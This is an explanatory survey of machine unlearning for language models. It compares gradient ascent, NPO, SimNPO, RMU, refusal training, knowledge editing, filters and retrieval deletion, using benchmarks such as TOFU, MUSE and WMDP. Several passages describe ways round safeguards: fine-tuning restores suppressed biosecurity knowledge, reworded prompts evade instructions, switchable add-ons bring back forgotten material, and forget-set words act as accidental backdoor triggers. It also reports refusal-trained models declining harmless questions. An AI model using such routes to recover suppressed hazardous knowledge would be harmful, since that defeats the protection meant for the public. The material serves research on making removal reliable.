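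Bourtoule and colleagues tested no language models, and developers seldom use SISA for them. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies it to convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images. One difficulty is combining the models' outputs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that a majority vote suits classification but not tasks such as generating data. Twenty language models asked to write a letter will write 20 different letters. A developer could average their probabilities for each next word, but would then have to run 20 models to produce one letter, and each would have been trained on only a twentieth of the text.

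Requests about language models also tend to involve information that appears in many places. Susan's messages, the newspaper's report of her race and Carlos's blog post could easily be in different shards. Hazardous knowledge would probably be in every shard, so removing it would mean retraining everything.

Storing the checkpoints would cost a trivial amount compared with training. Twenty shards of 50 slices each require 1,000 checkpoints, which would take up about 810 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3 405B at two bytes per parameter. At $0.023 per gigabyte a month, the lowest cloud price that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, storage would cost less than $20,000 a month.

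### Calculating the change instead of retraining

For a simple enough model, a company can directly calculate the effect of retraining. Guo and colleagues do this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an example by a weight and add up the results.

Training such a classifier finds the weights at which the loss is lowest. There, the gradients of all the records cancel out. If the company removes one record, the loss on the others at those weights slopes down towards a new lowest point. A Newton step estimates how far away that point is by dividing the slope by the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes.

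In the office salary example, the model guesses 50, and deleting the 104 leaves salaries of 30, 32 and 34. At 50, the slope of their summed squared errors is 2 × (20 + 18 + 16) = 108, and the curvature is 2 × 3 = 6. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step of 108 / 6 = 18, which lowers the guess from 50 to 32, the same value retraining would give.

With many weights, the slope becomes a list of numbers and the curvature becomes a table of them, called the Hessian. If w* is the trained set of weights, Δ is the deleted record's gradient (including its share of a penalty that keeps the weights small), and H is the Hessian for the remaining records, the new weights are

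w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the influence of the record, and unlearning methods built on this calculation are often called influence-based. They are also second-order methods, because they use curvature as well as slope.

The step is exact for squared errors because their curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature varies, so the step usually lands slightly off target and leaves a small slope. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of this leftover slope is at most

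4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of records, C limits the gradient of any single record, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The bound shrinks with more records or a stronger penalty, but too strong a penalty makes the classifier less accurate.

A small slope left in the loss after a deletion could reveal the deleted record, because the slope's direction depends on that record. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding noise to the loss before training, in the form of a random tilt. Someone who inspects the model afterwards can't reliably tell whether a slight slope came from the deletion or the tilt. For a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the noise has to be about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover slope. The errors from successive deletions add up, and once their total is more than the noise can hide, the company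 has to retrain the model. The guarantee doesn't cover models trained without the noise.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used a network trained on public images to extract features from photographs of scenes, then trained linear classifiers on those features. A version that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary classifier. Each deletion took about half a second, whereas training took two minutes. In a separate test on handwritten digits, atypical examples such as oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove, because they had the most influence on the weights and so used up the allowance for errors fastest.

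### Why the proof fails for deep networks

The proof requires a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, and the penalty ensures that it has only one lowest point. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and a retrained network may end up in a different one from the original. Developers also usually stop training before reaching the bottom of a valley, so the gradients don't cancel out as the calculation assumes. In some directions the curvature is close to zero or negative, and dividing by it can produce an enormous step or one in the wrong direction.

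Without these assumptions, the bound on the leftover slope no longer holds, and nobody knows how much noise would hide the slope. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support non-convex losses, though it can handle the last, linear layer of a deep network if the earlier layers were trained on public data or with differential privacy. Size is also a problem, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

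Removing data from some linear models is also difficult. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models with many weights relative to the number of records. Even for a single deletion, one Newton step requires so much noise that the noise damages what the model should keep. A second step reduces the error enough that far less noise is needed.

### Gauss-Newton unlearning for language models

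McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, adapt the Newton step to language models and give up the formal guarantee. Their method, K-FADE, replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix G, which measures how much the model's outputs on the retain set change when its parameters move. The basic update is

new parameters = old parameters + η · G⁻¹ · g,

where g is the gradient of a loss on the forget set and η sets the size of the step. Moving along g makes the model worse at reproducing the forget set. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shifts most of the change to parameters that matter little for the retain set. Suppose that changing either of two parameters would raise the loss on the forget set equally, but that the first has 100 times as much effect on the retain set, as measured by G. If the two effects are independent, K-FADE moves the second parameter 100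 times as far as the first. Simpler methods for language models use gradients without curvature, and have to balance forgetting against retention by trial and error.

The full matrix would be as unmanageable as the Hessian, so K-FADE approximates it one layer at a time. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 14,000 outputs has 56 million weights, and its full matrix would have about 3 quadrillion entries. K-FADE uses a method called K-FAC to approximate this matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together they have about 212 million entries. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently, which is a simplification, and the approximation is accurate only to the extent that they do.

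McKinney and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark to compare K-FADE with retraining. In TOFU, a model is fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. They used a single step to remove the facts about a tenth of the authors, then ran a statistical test comparing the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. A score near 1 means the test found little difference. K-FADE scored 0.85, and the best competing method scored 0.02.

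The two models can write different things despite a high score on that test. In a version with fewer authors to forget, McKinney and colleagues asked which genre the invented author Hina Ameen mainly writes in. The retrained model wrongly but fluently answered horror, while the K-FADE model repeated fragments of her name. TOFU also tests only the removal of fine-tuning data, for which retraining takes fairly little compute. Fitting the most accurate version of the curvature matrix took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, although K-FAC was faster and a developer can reuse the matrix for later requests.

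To test K-FADE on hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues used the WMDP questions and a 7-billion-parameter model. Eight steps reduced the model's biosecurity score from 64.3% to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. K-FADE also changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions little more than half as much as the best competing method did. McKinney and colleagues describe the aim here as output suppression and say their method isn't meant for people withdrawing their data, so it wouldn't give Susan the assurance she needs.

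Fine-tuning easily undid the suppression, restoring nearly all of the lost performance on the biosecurity questions after 200 steps. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles better than two competing methods did, but it did not resist fine-tuning on related documents, even harmless biology papers. Such brief training on harmless papers could hardly have taught the model all the missing answers, so much of the knowledge was probably still in its parameters.

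However, the owner of the weights can repeat the unlearning with little computation. McKinney and colleagues subtracted the original parameters from the unlearned ones and saved the difference. Adding it to the fine-tuned model lowered the model's biosecurity score again, even when the fine-tuning had used part of the forget set itself. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service could do this after every job, because the customers never handle the weights. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave this step out.

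## Adjusting a trained language model

Most unlearning methods for language models use only ordinary gradients, without the curvature that K-FADE uses. The developer fine-tunes a finished model on a new loss for a few dozen or a few hundred steps. This takes far less computation than retraining, but nobody can prove that the result resembles a model that was never trained on the data.

The losses nearly all have the same form:

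total loss = forget term + λ × retain term.

The forget term falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set changes in the way the developer wants. The retain term, weighted by λ, rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

The model assigns probability p(y|x) to a text y after a prompt x. The ordinary prediction loss is the average of −log p(y|x), written L_forget on the forget set and L_retain on the retain set.

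### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is −L_forget. Fine-tuning on it is called gradient ascent because it raises the ordinary loss on the forget texts, which lowers the probability the model assigns to them. To do this, a developer needs only the model's weights and the forget set.

One problem with gradient ascent is that most words in a text have little to do with what the developer wants to remove. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's model Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they give the example of a sentence in which Harry introduces himself. Making "Harry" less likely after "My name is" does little to remove the books and mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase. Even when gradient ascent makes the right word less likely, the model's next choice may be just as revealing. If the model becomes less likely to name Ron as Harry's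 best friend, it will probably name Hermione.

Another problem with gradient ascent is that its steps are small while a word is strongly memorised and largest once the word has almost disappeared. A language model gives each candidate word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each step lowers the score of a word to be forgotten in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. This factor is only 0.01 when p = 0.99, but rises to 0.99 when p = 0.01. In ordinary training, the steps shrink as the model gets the word right.

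Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log p can fall forever. The weights keep changing until the model produces gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on the TOFU benchmark, which has 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget two authors, it came closest to the retrained reference model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, it never came close. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

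Gradient ascent can damage a model without removing much of the targeted knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on biosecurity questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

### Gradient difference

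The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference minimises

−L_forget + λ × L_retain,

so each step makes the forget texts less likely and the retain texts more likely. A common variant penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set, compared with those of the original model. Either way, each step takes roughly twice the computation of gradient ascent, and the developer needs suitable retain data.

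The retain term slows the damage but doesn't remove its cause, which is that −L_forget has no lower limit. In Zhang and colleagues' test with two authors, adding a retain term to gradient ascent didn't prevent the collapse after the sixth step.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on real text in *Simplicity Prevails*, using the MUSE benchmark. With gradient difference, the model's score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 54.3 to 28.2 on news articles and from 67.0 to 0.1 on books. With plain gradient ascent, both scores fell to zero.

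How well the retain term works also depends on the contents of the retain set. A developer can sample some of the abilities a general-purpose model should keep, but nobody can list them all, and the retain term does not directly protect those the sample misses.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the model away from the forget text less strongly as that text becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method developers use to make models helpful, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. NPO treats each forget text as the worse answer, with no better answer to compare it with.

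Let r be the probability of the forget text under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. The forget term is the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This term can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the two methods then diverge:

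| How much less likely the forget text has become | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| e^10 (about 22,000 times) | 0.54 | 1 |
| e^20 (about 485 million times) | 0.24 | 1 |
| e^50 (about 5 × 10^21 times) | 0.013 | 1 |

Because r compares whole texts, a factor of e^50 spread over a 100-word text makes each word only e^0.5, or about 1.65, times less likely on average. A word that had a probability of 90% now has one of about 55%. The model has stopped reciting the passage but can still write English. At this point NPO has almost stopped changing the model, while gradient ascent would still be updating it at full weight.

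With a smaller β, the weight fades later. At β = 0.01, it is still 0.76 when the text is e^50 times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the new parameters and the original ones grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, it grows with the logarithm of that number, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof doesn't cover language models, but their experiments show the same pattern.

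On TOFU, with 10 authors to forget, only NPO and its variants produced a model that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the retrained one. With 20 authors, only NPO combined with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities. That model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, like a retrained model's.

The retain term also helped with forgetting, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to the retrained one on the forget set, but raising it to 5 moved it away again. They suspect that the retain term preserves the shape of a normal answer while NPO removes the specific facts; a model that has lost both is very different from a retrained one.

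NPO takes little computing power by the standards of language models. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments on two A100 graphics processors. The method needs the original model's probabilities for the forget texts, so the developer has to either calculate and store them or keep a copy of the original model.

### SimNPO and what a good score can hide

Fan and colleagues trace a weakness of NPO to its comparison with the original model. Since r is 1 for every text at the start, NPO at first gives the same weight to texts the model has memorised and texts it has barely learned. Its early steps therefore work much like gradient ascent, and they cause much of the damage to the model's other abilities. Long answers also contribute more to the gradient than short ones, because each word adds to it. On TOFU, the NPO model matched the retrained model less well on the shorter half of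 the forget set (0.58, where 1 is a perfect match) than on the longer half (0.81).

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average probability per word. If |y| is the number of words or word fragments in the forget text, and q is p(y|x)^(1/|y|), the forget term is the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + q^β),

and the weight on the gradient is

(1/|y|) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β).

If a 10-word answer and a 100-word answer have the same average probability per word, the shorter one gets ten times the weight, which offsets the longer one's extra words.

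With 10 TOFU authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79 for how closely the result matched the retrained model. A combined score for other abilities fell from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. That score averages questions about real people and the wider world with questions about the invented authors the model was supposed to remember. On those authors alone, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell much further, from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and 0.47 with NPO. Making a model forget some invented authors may therefore also remove much of what it learned about the others.

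On the MUSE news articles, the SimNPO model differed from the retrained model in another way. It recited the forgotten articles less than the retrained model, which had never been trained on them (a score of 2.3 against 20.8), but scored higher on questions about them (44.8 against 33.3). Lowering the probability of particular sentences evidently removes their wording more readily than the facts in them.

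Pushing a text's probability too low can also reveal that it was in the forget set, because a suspiciously unlikely text stands out as much as a suspiciously familiar one. MUSE tests whether an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data, and a score of zero matches the retrained model. The original model scored −98.7, while NPO scored 108.9 and SimNPO 72.9, both well past the target.

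### Redirecting the model's activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's internal processing instead of its outputs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU changes the model's weights so that the texts to be forgotten produce meaningless activations at one chosen layer.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as the average over forget texts of

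‖h(x) − c·u‖²

plus α times the average over retain texts of

‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the model's activation for the text x, and u is a fixed random direction. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α is the weight of the retain term. The first term moves the activations for every forget text towards the same arbitrary point, and the second keeps the activations for retain texts where they were. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless input whether the question is about anthrax or smallpox. Dang and colleagues show mathematically why this makes the model less confident about its next word, so that it gives wrong or garbled answers.

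RMU grew out of CUT, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions. CUT calculates its direction, rather than picking it at random, by subtracting the model's activations for a prompt such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for the same prompt with "a novice" in place of "an expert". Li and colleagues needed to update only three neighbouring layers, which saved enough memory to apply CUT to a model with 34 billion parameters.

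| Model and test | Before CUT | After CUT |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, biosecurity questions | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| 7B model, cybersecurity questions | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| 7B model, general knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| 34B model, biosecurity questions | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| 34B model, cybersecurity questions | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| 34B model, general knowledge | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on all of these tests, so CUT removed most of the models' measurable advantage over guessing on the hazardous questions, and little of their general knowledge. But the general knowledge they lost was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. The 7B model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which gave CUT little information about how to separate acceptable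 virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on the two subjects, but found that CUT worked better without them, because training on similar material can restore the knowledge that was just removed.

The researchers suggest that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. They didn't try to remove chemical knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

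RMU depends on settings that the developer has to find by trial and error. Dang and colleagues found it less effective in the middle and later layers, where activations tend to be longer. If an activation is longer than c, the length of the target, training never gets it to the target. Dang and colleagues' fix, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activation, without extra computation.

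A more worrying side effect is that a single word from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on a question about something else, as Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. Someone who names a pathogen while asking about the history of vaccination might get nonsense. The problem affects NPO and SimNPO as well as RMU. The paper's explanation is that unlearning works like a backdoor attack, in which somebody trains a model to malfunction whenever a trigger appears, except that the developer creates the triggers by accident.

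They conclude that these methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. The side effect doesn't prove this on its own, since a model could lose the knowledge and still fail when the words appear, but it does show a clear difference from retraining. A retrained model may know nothing about a pathogen, but mentioning the pathogen shouldn't make it fail at a history question. Adding small random noise to the activations for retain texts during unlearning makes the model less sensitive to the trigger words.

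### Refusals

A developer can also give the model something else to say. The forget term is then the ordinary prediction loss on a new answer y′:

average of −log p(y′|x).

If the replacement answer y′ is "I don't know", the model learns to decline to answer. This loss has a lower bound, so training stabilizes instead of diverging, and the model produces readable sentences. The developer needs the questions in the forget set and some retain data, but has to write very few answers.

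The usual failure is that the model declines too often. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered common-sense questions with "I don't know". In Fan and colleagues' test on TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, for authors it was supposed to remember, fell from 0.98 to 0.55, about as far as with SimNPO. The model also matched the retrained model extremely poorly, because a retrained model makes up an answer instead of declining.

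A refusal can even reveal that somebody made a request, if the chatbot chats freely about Susan's neighbours but not about her.

Some developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good behaviour instead of giving it an answer to copy. One method, RULE, rewards the model for refusing questions about the data to be forgotten, and adds closely similar but harmless questions so that it learns where to stop refusing. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning carries over better to questions outside the training set, but it is slower and less stable.

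### Substitute answers and the Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich wanted their model to respond to Harry Potter as if it had never been trained on the books. They needed to know what such a model would have predicted for every word in the books, so they combined two ways of estimating this.

The first was to make the model worse before making it better. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, so that it mentioned Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. They then compared the scores that the two models gave to each next word. A word whose score had risen in the extra-trained copy was probably specific to the books, so they lowered it:

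new score = original score − 5 × (rise in the extra-trained copy, or zero if there was none).

Suppose that after "His best friends were", the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "Sarah" at 5, and the copy scores them at 9 and 5. The new scores are 3 for "Ron" and 5 for "Sarah", so "Sarah" becomes the answer to train on.

This often fails when the original model is already nearly certain, because the extra training can hardly raise the score. So Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books and suggest generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the replacements into the text and recorded what the original Llama 2 predicted next. It might predict "art" after "Jon studies", whereas it would have predicted "magic" after "Harry Potter studies".

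Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered books, with these generic predictions as the target words. The aim was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Renaming Harry throughout the model wouldn't have worked, since a user could have swapped the names back. A sentence such as "Harry said, 'My name is Harry'" would have taught the model to predict "Jon" in place of the second "Harry", so they left out repeated names when calculating the loss.

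The final fine-tuning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 such hours to train Llama 2. After 120 steps, the probability the model gave to "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while the model lost no more than 2.6 percentage points on any of seven tests of general ability. Using only the extra-trained copy left the familiarity score high, and using only GPT-4's replacements reduced general abilities more than using both.

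The model retained some knowledge of Harry Potter. It still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and could supply the insult that wizards use for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for more leaks, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon argued that removing this knowledge was harder than they had reported.

The model also replaced the removed information with false statements. When asked who Harry Potter was, it described a British actor, writer and director. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that it denied in one answer that J.K. Rowling wrote the books, and in another that the series existed. Such mistakes about a fictional wizard are fairly harmless, but the same method applied to a real person could create the kind of false statement that Brian Hood complained about. A substitute for Susan's phone number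 might be somebody else's number.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on other material. Fantasy novels are full of invented names that GPT-4 could already identify and replace. A chemistry textbook has few such names, and its ideas don't depend on particular words.

### Knowledge editing and other targeted changes

Qiu and colleagues distinguish knowledge editing from unlearning by their aims. An editor replaces one fact with another and so must specify what the model should say afterwards, whereas someone who wants a fact removed may not care what the model says instead.

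Many editing methods first locate the part of the network that supplies the fact and then calculate a small change to it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. When the prompt mentions Susan's home town, the input is a list of numbers k, and the output Wk leads the model to say "Philadelphia". The editor finds an output v that leads the model to say "Boston" instead. In the simplest version, the new weights are

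W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the new output. An input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The forget and retain terms become two conditions on a single calculation, which is fast once the editor has found k and v.

In practice, inputs for related prompts overlap, so an edit may change answers it shouldn't, or fail to change the answer to a reworded question. The method also works one fact at a time, so an editor can correct a date of birth but would have to list thousands of separate facts to remove the hazardous knowledge behind the WMDP questions. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old fact.

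PISCES, a related method, targets a concept instead of a single fact. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. With these features, it finds directions in the weights associated with the concept and removes those directions. According to Xu and colleagues, PISCES harmed other knowledge less than the methods its developers compared it with. But it can remove only what the autoencoder has isolated, and training an autoencoder takes far more work than making the edit.

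A cruder approach is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material, calculate how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original model's weights. In Fan and colleagues' test on news articles, this raised the model's score for reciting the articles from 58.3 to 77.4 instead of lowering it.

Developers can also put the whole change in a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight table and adds the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-8 add-on has about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 17 million. A company can keep a separate add-on for each deletion request and combine them as needed. But the original weights are still there, and Qiu and colleagues point out that anyone who can switch off the add-on gets the forgotten material back.

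### Instructions and filters

A company that only wants to control what its service says may not need to change the model's weights. The simplest method is a hidden instruction in the prompt telling the model not to discuss a topic. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), an unchanged Llama 2 with such guardrails answered as if it had never heard of Hagrid's magical creatures.

In-context unlearning instead puts the forget examples in the prompt with wrong labels, along with other examples with correct labels. In tests on classification, this made the model less confident about the forget examples without reducing its accuracy on others. It works even if the company rents the model and has no access to the weights. But the company has to keep the forget examples, as it would for a filter, and send them with every query.

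Filters check the user's question, the model's answer, or both, and substitute a fixed reply if they detect the forbidden topic. A simple filter requires little extra computation. More elaborate systems, such as ALU, pass a draft answer through several AI agents that find the sensitive parts, rewrite them and check the result, which takes several times as much computation per reply.

When filters fail, they tend to fail completely. On TOFU, the guarded model gave either the fixed reply or the correct answer word for word. Instructions fail in a similar way if a user finds wording that gets around them.

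It is also possible to intervene between the model and its words. Unlearning from logit difference trains a smaller assistant model to do the reverse of what the developer wants, so that it remembers the forget set and little else. Whenever the main model is about to choose a word, the system subtracts the assistant's scores:

final score = main model's score − a × assistant's score,

where a sets the strength of the subtraction. Words that the assistant strongly favours drop out. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report that this preserves other abilities well and is easy to reverse, but the company has to run two models for every word. It also has to keep an assistant whose main skill is reciting the material it wants to suppress.

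### Deleting from retrieval stores and agent memory

Many chatbots use a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt. An AI agent may also keep notes about a user between conversations. These documents and notes are ordinary data, so a company can delete them completely if it finds every copy.

Suppose the company in Susan's case also runs a support assistant that can search customers' old messages. The company has split these messages into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for its search index. It may also have saved frequent answers in a cache. After one conversation, the assistant saved the note "Susan has diabetes" in its memory and later passed it to another agent that arranges deliveries. If the company deletes only the original messages, the assistant could still use any of the copies.

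Xu and colleagues therefore treat removal from such a system as a sequence of tasks. The company has to establish what the request covers and which components it controls, trace the copies, delete them, update everything derived from them, test the result, and test it again after later changes. Retesting matters because the system may rebuild an index from an old backup every night. If an outside supplier holds a copy, the supplier's confirmation of deletion does not verify that the copy is gone.

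Some retrieval-based methods are called unlearning but delete nothing. One adds entries to the retrieval store that label certain information as confidential. These entries act as instructions in the model's prompt, so the model refuses to reveal the information.

Deleting data from a store does not change the model's weights, so companies that expect deletion requests have a good reason to keep personal data in a store and not train on it.

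### Choosing a method

No method is best for every purpose, and even the rankings on a single benchmark depend on what counts as success. Xu and colleagues describe OpenUnlearning's comparison of methods on the TOFU benchmark, which gave each one a combined score for forgetting, privacy and preserving other abilities. RMU suppressed the forgotten facts more than SimNPO did, but SimNPO ranked higher because it did less damage. Gradient difference also suppressed the facts strongly, but scored lower because its outputs on them differed so much from the retrained model's. Leaving privacy out of the score reversed the ranking in gradient difference's favour.

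The choice of method should depend on the complaint. A company that wants its chatbot to stop giving out Susan's phone number can filter the number today, delete her stored messages, and leave them out of the next training run. Adjusting the weights in the meantime may help, but it wouldn't prove to her that the number is gone. For a company worried about hazardous knowledge, RMU combined with filters makes more sense, as long as the company can accept a model that is poor at virology.

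Developers who adjust the weights can also expect to spend more time testing the model than fine-tuning it, because most of these methods have at least two settings that can ruin it.

| Method | Access needed | Data needed | Cost | Effect on other abilities | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Weights | Forget set | Very low | Often destroys them | The tested texts are less likely |
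| Gradient difference | Weights | Forget and retain sets | Low | Often severe damage | The tested texts are less likely |
| NPO and SimNPO | Weights; for NPO, also the original model's probabilities | Forget set, and in practice a retain set | Low | Moderate overall, larger for closely related facts | The tested outputs resemble a retrained model's, if the developer has one to compare |
| RMU | Weights and activations | Texts on the unwanted topic, and general texts | Low, with only a few layers to update | Small overall, large in neighbouring subjects | The model does little better than guessing on the tested questions |
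| Refusals | Weights | Forget questions and a retain set | Low | Refuses harmless questions | The model declines the tested questions |
| Substitute answers | Weights | Forget texts with new target words | Low, plus the work of producing the targets | Small in the Harry Potter tests, but the model may state falsehoods | The model gives different answers to the tested prompts |
| Knowledge editing | Weights | The old fact and its replacement | Very low for each fact | Small if the edit is precise | The model gives the new answer to the tested wordings |
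| Instructions in the prompt | Control of the prompt | A description of the topic, or examples | A longer prompt for every query | May refuse related questions | The service withholds the topic in the tested cases; the weights are unchanged |
| Filters | Control of inputs or outputs | A list of terms, or a classifier | A check on every query | Blocks some harmless answers | The service blocks the tested cases; the weights are unchanged |
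| Deletion from stores and memory | Control of every copy | The record and a map of its copies | Low for each record, but tracing copies takes work | None on the model itself | The record is gone from the stores that the company checked |

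## Scoring how well a model has forgotten

An unlearning method should make a model forget the right things, keep its other abilities, and do so at a reasonable cost. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists all three requirements, and a bad method can do well on a score that leaves one out. Replacing every parameter with a random number removes the unwanted data at almost no cost, but it also destroys the model's abilities. Leaving the model alone preserves its abilities but removes nothing. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data does well on both forgetting and keeping abilities, but can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

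Computation is the simplest of the three requirements to measure. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) allows it to grow only in proportion to the number of examples to forget, so removing 20 people may take ten times as much computation as removing two. Researchers argue mainly about the other two requirements.

Forgetting is harder to score because a model without the relevant information has no single right way to respond. A model that was never trained on text about Susan might decline to answer a question about her, make something up, or guess correctly.

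### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where it learned this | How researchers check its other abilities | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the wider world | Yes |
| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Questions about the retain set | Yes |
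| RWKU | Famous people, from a list of 200 | Original training | Questions on neighbouring topics, and general tests | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Original training | Tests of general knowledge and conversation | No |

Maini and colleagues invented fictional authors so that they would know exactly where a model had learned about each one. They gave GPT-4 details such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' jobs, and had it write 20 questions and answers per author. In a first attempt without these details, most authors were born in the 1970s and many of their books had "shadows" or "tides" in the title. These patterns came from GPT-4's training data and could have given other models a second source for the facts.

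Maini and colleagues score retained ability with three measures on each of three sets of questions. One measure, ROUGE-L, is how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. They combine the nine results with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if even one result is low. If eight results are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

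*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses six criteria based on what two groups would want. People who own the data want the model to stop reciting it, stop answering questions about it, and give no sign that it was ever in the training set. The company running the model wants to keep its other abilities, remove large amounts of data, and handle one request after another. The last two matter because requests don't all arrive at once. When the set of news articles to be forgotten grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million words and word fragments, the models lost more of their other abilities. Those abilities also tended to decline over four successive requests.

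RWKU is closer to a real request in one respect, because the developer receives only a person's name and the model, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues point out that handing over private data again for unlearning could leak it, and that nobody can find every training text that mentions a famous person. They therefore had the model write texts about each person and used those as the forget set.

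The RWKU benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten famous people, using 13,131 questions and prompts about these targets and 11,379 about neighbouring topics. A model that has forgotten Stephen King, for example, shouldn't know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Scores depend heavily on the form of the question. Training Llama 3 8B to say it didn't know reduced its score on ordinary questions about the targets from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score for filling in blanks in sentences about them fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. Its score on ordinary questions about neighbouring topics fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

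Famous people suit a benchmark because most models can already answer questions about them, but they are an odd choice for a privacy test. Maini and colleagues expect most deletion requests to come from private people who appear in a few documents, and think removing information about a president or a pop star matters much less.

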